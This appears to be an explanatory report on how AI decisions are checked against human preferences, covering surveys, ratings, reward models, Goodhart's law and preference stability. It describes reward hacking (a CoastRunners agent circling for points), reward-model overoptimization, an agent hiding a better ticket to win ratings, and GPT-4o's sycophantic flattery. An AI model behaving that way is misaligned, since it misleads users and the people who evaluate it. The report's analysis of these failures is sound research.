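# Standards for judging whether AI decisions match what people want

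## What does it mean to check an AI decision against what people want?

AI systems now make many choices on people's behalf when they answer questions, rank posts, draft letters and buy things. To check whether such a choice matched what people wanted, we have to compare it with something, usually what people say, how they behave, what they would pay, or what they conclude after discussing the matter. This report calls anything used for that comparison a standard.

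Whether an AI decision matches what a person wants can depend on the standard used to judge it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to book "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick a flight with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would rather avoid but never thought to rule out. To use invented figures, suppose the agent finds a $640 ticket with a 14-hour layover and a $790 ticket with a 2-hour one, and buys the $640 ticket.

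The booking is correct when judged by the instruction. But the traveller has twice paid $200 more to avoid a long layover, and avoiding this one would have cost only $150 more, so those past choices suggest the booking is wrong. Suppose the traveller is now asked the most they would pay to avoid this layover, and says $120. By that answer the booking is right, because the shorter trip costs $150 more. Then suppose the traveller's employer convenes a panel of staff, who discuss travel policy and agree on a rule that allows no layover above eight hours and no fare above $750. Both tickets break that rule, so under it the agent should have looked for another flight or come back with a question.

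Nobody lied or miscounted, and there are innocent explanations for why the traveller paid $200 then but offers $120 now. Perhaps the earlier trips ended in a morning meeting, or somebody else was paying, or people answer questions about money differently from how they act when they pay. Each explanation favours a different standard, and we can't tell from the booking alone which is true.

### Preferences and the evidence for them

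The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "a person prefers X to Y". The traveller who asked for "the cheapest flight" expressed a wish, but had not yet seen the two tickets and so could not have compared them. The encyclopedia also notes that people usually care about the result a thing brings. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to light a fire or build a shelter. Likewise, a 14-hour layover looks quite different to a traveller with a sister in the layover city.

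People's preferences can also have gaps. If a person would fill a gap in only one way after a little thought, that answer can be measured. If they could fill it in several ways, or couldn't fill it at all, the method of asking may help create the answer it records.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether behaviour is good evidence of preference, because the two are the same thing. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the more common view is that a preference is a state of mind and behaviour is evidence of it, sometimes poor evidence.

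That evidence comes in four kinds. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a written description. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices or behavior, including engagement (time spent, clicks, replies, return visits). *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get one option rather than another. A *deliberated preference* is what people say they want after balanced information and structured discussion.

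These categories overlap. The OECD classes a survey question about willingness to pay as a stated-preference method, while money that someone has actually handed over is behaviour. Payment measures differ from the others because their unit is money, which lets us say how strongly a person prefers an option as well as which option they prefer. On-the-spot ratings, such as a thumbs-up given right after reading an AI answer, are also hard to classify. They are something a person says, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, treat them as revealed preferences because they use the ratings to work out which features of an answer people reward.

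Some papers use "stated" and "revealed" for the preferences of the AI model itself. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that 24 language models endorsed in the abstract with the choices the same models made in written dilemmas. The match depended heavily on the method. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed "equal" and "depends" as replies to the abstract questions. The study measures whether a model is consistent with itself, but a perfectly consistent model could still make decisions people don't want, such as booking the wrong flight.

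### Gabriel's six goals

The four families are kinds of evidence. What an AI system should match is a separate question. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, gives a widely used list of options. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers six goals, mostly for an agent that serves one person, and finds difficulties with each.

The agent could follow *instructions*, but carrying them out literally can produce results the user didn't want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In a milder case, an agent asked for a cheap flight might book one with a 14-hour layover. The agent could instead follow *expressed intentions*, which requires enough understanding of language and custom to know that people who ask for a cheap flight rarely want to spend the night in an airport. Gabriel thinks the gap between instructions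 and intentions is well worth closing. However, intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will meet situations about which its user has formed no intention.

*Revealed preferences* avoid the need for instructions, but they are hard to interpret. Many sets of aims would make the same behaviour the best choice. The traveller, for example, may have paid the extra $200 because they hate airports or because they are loyal to an airline. Gabriel also doubts that such preferences deserve authority even when we can interpret them. People choose things that harm them, some people want to restrict or hurt others, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little.

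Perhaps the agent should follow *informed preferences*, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. This would deal with the case of a traveller who did not know that the layover airport shuts at night. But nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so someone has to correct the preferences that people actually show and defend that correction. A well-informed person can also still want to do harm.

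The last two goals go beyond preferences. An agent guided by the user's *interests* would do what is objectively best for them, taking into account goods such as health, security and friendship. Gabriel objects that stealing might be in someone's interest even if they have no right to steal. An agent guided by *values* would do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Gabriel leans towards this option because principles can include the other goals and limit them, but he leaves open which principles to use and who gets to choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them more narrowly as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else.

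Much of this list cannot be measured directly. Instructions and purchases leave a record, but informed preferences do not. The nearest practical substitute is deliberation, in which people get facts and time to think before being asked again. Willingness to pay is not on the list; Gabriel mentions markets mainly to warn that prices miss or distort the value of things like friendship and justice. Developers have tended to work with what is easy to record. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which restates Gabriel's options, notes a heavy reliance on preferences, including those inferred from clicks, and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient. Some critics, including Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), go further and reject preferences as the goal.

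### Evaluating a system and training it

People can use a standard to evaluate decisions that an AI system has already made, or to train the system until it scores well. Flaws in the standard matter much more in training than in evaluation.

Suppose a travel company wants satisfied customers but cannot measure satisfaction at the moment of booking, so it trains its agent to find low fares instead. The fare is then a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for the real goal. It works fairly well among the tickets people ordinarily buy, since people prefer to pay less for similar comfort. But training pushes the agent to search the whole market for the lowest fare, and the cheapest tickets are cheap because they include a 14-hour layover, use an airport two hours from town, or combine separate bookings that strand the traveller when the first plane is late. The harder the agent searches,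 the more the low fares it finds are due to drawbacks that matter to the traveller but that the fare doesn't measure.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the law to Goodhart's 1984 work and reports the effect across a wide range of environments in which software agents learn by trial and error. Gabriel cites a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

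Developers of chat assistants commonly rely on a proxy too. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then train a separate *reward model* to give every answer a score, adjusting it until the difference between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. The usual formula is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = r(A) − r(B)

where P(A) is the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) is A's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will pick the leader about 73% of the time. After that the reward model takes the place of the people. The assistant produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the assistant. Researchers call the procedure reinforcement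 learning from human feedback. It commits them to the assumption that one number per answer can represent what people prefer, which fails for anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

How far can one push such a proxy before it breaks? Testing this with real people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a large "gold" reward model in the raters' place and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices and optimised answers against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For the simplest method, which is to draw n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed the curve

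R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of a statistical distance, grows as selection moves the answers away from what the system would have produced without it. The constant α reflects how much a roughly correct proxy helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that help. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

Larger proxy models and more comparison data reduce the damage. Making the assistant larger did not help in these experiments, since larger assistants gained less from the optimisation and overshot by about as much. The gold model is itself only a model, so strictly the curve describes a small model diverging from a large one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) nonetheless describes the same pattern for real human preferences, where performance improves at first and then often declines.

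The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so developers cannot use it to find where the peak was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tells developers to evaluate the finished system with human judgments kept out of training, along with safety tests and prompts designed to provoke failure. Similarly, a travel company that trained its agent on fares cannot use falling fares to prove that the agent serves travellers better.

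### Three tests for a standard

Most arguments about which standard to trust are about whether it reflects what people want, whether it gives the same answer when applied twice, and whether it still works once a system is optimised against it.

Tracking is hard to test because nobody can directly observe what people want and compare it with the decision. In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) suggest defining the concept clearly and then examining whether the instrument measures it, an approach borrowed from fields that have long measured things that can't be observed directly. One can check indirectly whether two methods agree, whether a measurement predicts later choices, and whether it changes when it should (a traveller should pay more to avoid fourteen hours than to avoid four).

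Even these checks can mislead. Chen and colleagues analysed data on 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. When the researchers measured an attribute by features computed from the text, they found no link between what people said they cared about and what they rated highly. They did find a link when they measured the attribute by how other participants had perceived the model behind the answer. A mismatch between what people say and how they rate may therefore come from how the analyst measured the attributes. Where stated and revealed preferences really do diverge, Ellis and Huang concede that the person's true preferences may be unclear.

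Repeatability is easier to check. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session in shuffled order. On average, people changed their answer to an identical pair 6–20% of the time, more often when some considerations favoured one patient and some the other. People can also be inconsistent when the stakes are lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, a tiny sample. Two replies would agree 68% of the time if each independently matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a system that always followed the settled preference would then disagree with one reply in five.

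People sometimes change their answers for the better, for example after thinking harder about who should get a kidney. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then match the earlier answer, the later one or neither. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) makes the narrower, hard-to-dispute point that a method whose results shift unpredictably is an unreliable way to find stable preferences, even when people have them.

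A standard can pass both of these tests and still fail under optimisation. The fare is repeatable to the cent and a fair guide among ordinary tickets, but it becomes a poor guide when an agent searches for the lowest one. Keeping a standard out of training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company that builds twenty versions of its agent and releases the one with the best evaluation score has still optimised against the evaluation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this same method of drawing many samples and keeping the best. The system can also influence some standards directly. An agent cannot change what the traveller paid on earlier trips, but if its reward is the traveller's rating straight after booking, it can raise that rating by never mentioning the $790 ticket.

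## What can be learned by asking people what they want?

Asking people what they want can reveal preferences that their past choices don't show, including objections to options nobody has yet offered them. A traveller who has never spent a night in an airport can still say how much they would dislike it. People can also give reasons, which help predict what they would want in new cases. Someone who avoids long layovers because they can't sleep in public will probably dislike an overnight coach too, while someone who avoids them only because they worry about missing a meeting may not mind it.

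Some wishes don't show in behaviour. People may want a wilderness to survive even if they never intend to visit it, and environmental economists call this kind of worth *passive-use value*. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, one estimate put the losses from cancelled recreation at $4 million. A survey estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012), written by the economist who led the survey, gives both figures. If the survey was even roughly right, a standard based on visits alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

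In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI model should behave and found that 18% objected to a model that is biased or tries to sway its users. A log of users' actions wouldn't show whether an assistant had respected that wish, because a user it had quietly steered may act just like one who changed their mind for good reasons.

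### Four ways of asking

*Surveys* put the same questions to many people, which makes it easy to count answers and compare groups. But they only collect answers to questions the researcher thought to ask, usually in the researcher's words.

*Written instructions* let people raise whatever they like and attach conditions to it, but someone then has to interpret the text. Two people independently sorted a sample of the descriptions in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study into a fixed list of values, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model doing the same sorting agreed with a human reader about as well (0.55). So two careful readers, human or machine, will often interpret the same instruction differently.

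An AI system's *constitution* is a short list of principles that its developer wants it to follow. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method of training models with one. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better, and those judgments replace human comparisons in training. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model, but a few people usually write the list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that Anthropic's 2023 version drew on the UN's human rights declaration and the work of AI laboratories, and that it handled cultural difference partly by telling the model to prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience, which leaves the model to predict what such an audience thinks.

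*Forced choices* between described cases avoid asking people for principles. The kidney questions mentioned earlier are an example, and a researcher usually asks about dozens of pairs of patients. The analysis commonly uses the same formula as the reward models described earlier, except that each patient's score is now a weighted sum of facts about them:

r(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact, such as the years of life that patient A would gain, and each w is the weight this respondent seems to give it. Suppose someone's answers imply a weight of 0.1 for each year gained and 0.4 for each dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than B (worth 1.0), but B has two more dependents (worth 0.8). A scores 0.2 higher, so the formula predicts that this respondent will pick A about 55% of the time. The researcher can then use a few dozen answers to predict choices between millions of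 pairs that the respondent never saw. The predictions assume that people decide by adding up the weighted facts, and that the list includes everything they care about.

### Saying and paying

People can say in a survey that they would pay for something without having to pay. Economists call the resulting gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. They have argued about it most fiercely over environmental damage, where the disputed method is *contingent valuation*. A typical survey describes a government programme that would prevent some harm, states what it would cost the household, and asks the respondent to vote yes or no. Different respondents see different costs, and researchers estimate what people would pay from how quickly support falls as the cost rises.

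Exxon settled the Alaskan case for about $3 billion and then held a conference of research it had sponsored, which concluded overall that the method was unreliable. NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, appointed a panel of experts to advise it on whether to allow such surveys in future damage claims. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes several experiments that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. In one, researchers asked some people whether they would contribute to keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and gave a similar group the chance to contribute on the spot. More people were willing to contribute when the money was hypothetical, but the amounts they named were about the same as the amounts others actually gave. In a study of strawberries, the survey overestimated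 how many people would buy at a given price, sometimes by as much as 50%.

The panel was more worried that people offered as much, on average, to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. One explanation is that they were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, in which case the number of birds hardly matters. If so, their offers show that they approve of the programme but reveal little about how much they value the birds.

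Arrow and colleagues nevertheless concluded that well-run surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" when a court assesses damages. They did not think a survey could determine the amount within narrow limits.

Nearly twenty years later, one issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing assessments of what researchers had learned since. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) called the method hopeless. He argued that surveys still overstate value, that people still demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and that answers still don't vary as they should with the size of what is on offer. In his view, many respondents have no settled preference and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

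Carson's article in the same issue accepts that purely hypothetical questions inflate the figures. In experiments that compared what people promised with what they actually paid, the median ratio was 1.35. But he argues that a good survey isn't purely hypothetical. If respondents believe that the government may act on the result, and that they will have to pay if it does, they have every reason to answer a yes-or-no question honestly. When the request is for a voluntary donation, though, someone who wants the rivers protected does best to promise money, so that the campaign goes ahead, and then let other people fund it. If he is right, the extra promises in the Montana study could reflect strategy as much as carelessness.

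He also responds to the bird study. Respondents learned that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and an ecologist might well treat those as the same small loss. When another researcher repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger one.

The broadest evidence on Carson's side is his and his colleagues' review of 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates from behaviour, such as what people spend to reach a fishing site. On average the survey estimate was 0.89 times the behavioural one, so the surveys did not inflate values overall. However, these comparisons only cover things that people use, so they can't validate a survey about a coast nobody in the sample will ever visit. Such cases were the main reason for having the surveys. Carson himself notes that published ratios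 cluster either near one or at very high values, as if researchers had published the result they expected. Both sides also had interests in the dispute, since Exxon had paid for much of the early criticism and Carson had worked on the government's damage claim. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) offers counter-arguments to Hausman but claims only that the debate is still open.

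The most useful lesson for AI is that it matters whether people expect their answer to have consequences for them. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight will have to take that flight, but someone who tells a survey that an AI system should cite a source for every claim doesn't have to read the longer answers. Survey answers like this need more caution, but dividing them by 1.35 would not correct them. That number comes from experiments about money, and the NOAA panel doubted that any mechanical correction was possible even for answers about money.

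### When the question shapes the preference

Hausman's charge that people invent their answers has roots in psychology. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people's preferences between two bets could reverse depending on how an experimenter asked about them. Here is a pair of bets from this line of research:

| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
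| Safer bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | lose $1 | +$3.86 |
| Riskier bet | 11 in 36 to win $16 | lose $1.50 | +$3.85 |

When asked which of two bets they would rather play, many people choose the safer one. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. In a made-up example, a person wants $6 for the riskier bet and $3.50 for the safer one. Since they would surely rather have $6 than $3.50, the prices imply that they prefer the riskier bet, which they have just turned down. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and repeated them in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals remained.

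The usual explanation is that each question draws attention to a different feature. People asked to name a price start from the $16 and don't lower it enough, while people asked to choose focus more on the odds. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent.

Here a change of question pushes most people the same way, so the effect doesn't cancel out over many respondents as random error would. It also occurs outside gambling. Arrow and colleagues noted that on most attitude questions, close to a quarter of Americans choose "don't know" when the survey offers it and pick a side when it doesn't. Fewer people agree to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it.

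Carson replies that buyers in markets behave inconsistently too, so the problem isn't specific to surveys. That is a fair reply to Hausman, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a standard. A reward model trained on choices between these bets would score the safer one higher, while a model trained on selling prices would score the riskier one higher. Collecting more answers of either kind would only increase each model's confidence in its ranking.

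### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to use forced choices as guidance for machines was a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided who should die, for example two elderly pedestrians or a young passenger. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported gathering almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest tendencies were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These tendencies varied in strength by region. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Another team proposed using such answers to build a voting system that would settle a car's dilemmas automatically.

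The sample is skewed because people chose to visit the site, and young men were heavily over-represented. Reweighting the answers could reduce that problem. The cases are harder to defend. Visitors to the site saw labels such as "doctor" and "burglar", but a real car can't distinguish between the two or predict with certainty who will die if it swerves. Nearly all the useful decisions, such as how fast to drive past a school, come before an emergency.

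The format also made visitors choose a victim, so they couldn't say that the car should ignore a person's age or status, which may have been their real answer. In a 2020 reply, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered the option of treating the two sides equally, and most people chose it for traits such as sex and social status. In the original data, a visitor who thinks cars should favour executives over homeless people looks the same as one who thinks status is irrelevant but had to choose.

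Finally, a majority may want a car to do something it should not do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing between victims by age or sex in 2017, so its rules conflict with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues presented their results as information for policymakers, who might have good reasons to depart from them, and that seems the right use. At most, the survey shows where the public would resist a rule, and only if people would have given the same answer to a fairer question.

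### Do people repeat their own answers?

Surveys like the Moral Machine usually take each person's answer once and treat it as that person's view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by paying people to judge kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session in shuffled order, as in the study by Keswani and colleagues. The researchers analysed the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions.

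They defined stability as the share of a person's answers that went to whichever patient that person chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. On pairs where almost everybody agreed, stability was about 99% or higher. On the three contested pairs in the second study, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Two independent answers from a person with 86% stability would match only about 76% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the repeated ratings of AI answers. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

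Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 for the others. They also changed their answers more often when they appeared to value the two patients about equally. The correlation between the gap in the patients' scores and the stability of the answers was 0.43. Part of that correlation may come from the method, because the researchers calculated the scores from answers that included the repeated pairs. But it is consistent with the slower responses and with the common-sense expectation that people waver more on close calls.

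The researchers then asked how much this matters for a machine that learns from one session. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The 79.6% figure understates how consistent people are, because models trained on so few answers would differ somewhat even if the person always followed the same rule. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and trained models on those, the models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So roughly half of the disagreement between one person's models comes from the small samples, and the rest probably reflects real changes in how people answered.

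Pooling many people's answers would reduce some of this inconsistency, but it has drawbacks. In one contested pair, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient, a lead too small to mean much when individuals changed their minds so often. Pooling also discards differences between people that a personal assistant should respect. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used answers gathered over two weeks, models of individuals predicted choices better than models of the group did.

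Everyone gives the kidney to a patient who is better off on every count, so only close calls show how a person trades years of life against dependents. People are also least likely to repeat their answers to close calls. Some of this wavering may be indifference, which is a stable attitude. A system could record it if the survey allowed people to say that either patient would do. The samples were small and American, and participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or people on the waiting list might answer more or less steadily.

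### What people say when they use their own words

Forced choices hide people's reasons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead studied open-ended answers, in which respondents told an imaginary AI model, in a few sentences, what characteristics it should always show and what behaviour they didn't want to see. Each answer is in effect a short constitution for the model. The answers came from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with thin coverage of Africa and South America.

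Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness, at 23%. Most people who wanted truth wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant differed. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted authoritative sources, preferably an expert consensus, and a smaller group pointed to methods such as peer review. A few wanted unpopular facts, or facts they believed others were censoring.

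These definitions of truthfulness lead to the same answer about the boiling point of water, but they can lead to different answers about a disputed medical treatment. One user wants the expert consensus, another wants dissenting views covered equally, and a third distrusts the experts. If developers treat "49% want truthfulness" as a shared instruction, they will have to choose one of these meanings without having asked people which one they meant.

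People disagreed on other matters, such as whether AI should seem human. Among the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted AI to seem human and 33% did not. Some asked for warmth they knew was fake, and others found the idea creepy.

Many respondents also distinguished what an AI system should do *by default* from what it should do *if requested*. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another made a similar exception for abusive language. A user who wants no insults in ordinary replies may want many in a villain's dialogue. A simple comparison of two answers records which one the person preferred, but not the conditions that preference depends on. A reward model can learn some conditions from the prompts, given enough examples, but it has no direct way to learn that the user regards one behaviour as the default and the other as an exception they control.

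The survey answers averaged 40 words, and half the respondents finished all of the roughly 20 questions within 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what came to mind first. Many of the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness probably took it for granted. The percentages therefore show which wishes came to mind, but they are a poor guide to how much people would give up for them.

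### What careful design can and cannot repair

Several of these faults have known remedies. The NOAA panel recommended long interviews, preferably in person, using a description of the programme that interviewers had already tested for comprehension. Respondents should hear about alternatives and other uses for their money just before the main question. They should be able to decline to vote, and should explain their vote afterwards. Researchers should also tell one group of respondents about a harm and another group about a larger one, then check that the answers differ, in case the bird result recurs. All this takes work, and Carson's questionnaire for the Exxon Valdez ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards.

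Much of this would apply to questions about AI. A survey could ask people what they mean by "truthful" and show them two answers that fit different definitions. It could include "treat everyone the same" or "either is fine" as answer choices, and repeat the difficult questions a week later. It could also ask about tradeoffs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which training a model to be warmer made it less accurate, so a useful survey would ask how much accuracy people would give up for warmth.

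Surveys also work better with relative questions than with absolute ones. Arrow and colleagues observed that market researchers are better at predicting which of two products people will prefer than how much they will pay for either. They suggested valuing a few standard oil spills thoroughly and then asking people whether a new spill was better or worse than those. Similarly, people may be able to say that an AI agent's mistake is worse than a familiar one, even when they can't put a figure on either.

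Better questions won't remove a preference reversal, because choosing between options and pricing them are both reasonable ways to ask, and there is no reason to treat one answer as truer than the other. Better questions also won't give people a firm view on a choice they find close. The more a survey informs its respondents, the less they resemble everyone else. The NOAA panel worried that a demanding survey could end up with a sample of "specially instructed quasi-experts", whose answers might be better considered but would no longer show what the public currently thinks.

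## Do ratings given right after an answer show whether it served the user?

People rate answers they have just read, whereas surveys mostly ask about hypothetical ones. Chat assistants often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and some occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. Developers use these ratings more than any other standard, both to train assistants and to compare them.

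There are good reasons to use ratings given right after an answer. They cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the person who asked the question, who usually knows better than a researcher what they wanted. Users rate text that a system actually produced, so nobody has to interpret a general wish such as "be truthful". Because users bring new questions every day, ratings also cover uses that a fixed exam would miss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mostly criticises public voting on AI answers, but even it credits the voting with filling a gap that multiple-choice tests had left.

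Ratings given right after an answer come too early to show reliably whether it served the user. Someone who has just read an answer can judge whether it is clear, polite and on topic, but often can't tell whether it is true or whether they will be glad they followed it. For example, a traveller may give a thumbs-up to an agent that found a $640 ticket, and only later spend 14 hours in an airport.

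### How votes become scores

The best-known collection of such ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and whose operator now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operator could simply count how often each model wins, but then a model that had faced weak opponents would look strong. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score s, such that

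P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

This is the earlier reward-model formula, rearranged, with one score per AI model instead of one per answer. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

If A wins 64% of its votes against B, the formula gives a score gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Leaderboards usually multiply this by about 174 to convert it to the Elo scale used in chess, which gives A a lead of about 100 points. If B also beats C 64% of the time, A leads C by 200 points, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two.

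Such predictions greatly reduce the number of votes needed, but they assume that one number describes a model's strength for every voter and every request. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, the result depends on how many visitors want poems. The gap between their scores also measures how often people prefer A, not how much better they think it is.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. A company can track the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, or train a model to predict that share and use the prediction as a reward. Either way, the ratings come only from users who bother to click.

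### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

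OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

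Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings instead, and later called this "the wrong call".

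The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training, so the model could score better on them without serving users better.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change might have contributed, but it didn't report a test that separated their effects. It did admit in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

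### Experiments with flattering advice

Unlike OpenAI's account, experiments can show what would have happened to the same users with a less agreeable model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either backed that person or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chat assistant that either affirmed their actions or didn't.

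The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

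People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more inclined to come back to it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI system had, though the text was the same. Participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. Ratings can therefore depend on who people think wrote an answer, and people who rate an AI system's advice lower are no less influenced by it.

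It is harder to say whether the higher ratings were mistaken. The imagined disputes at least had an outside verdict, though it came from a Reddit forum with its own norms. In the live chats nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The less flattering replies also disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Part of the difference in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism rather than liking for flattery.

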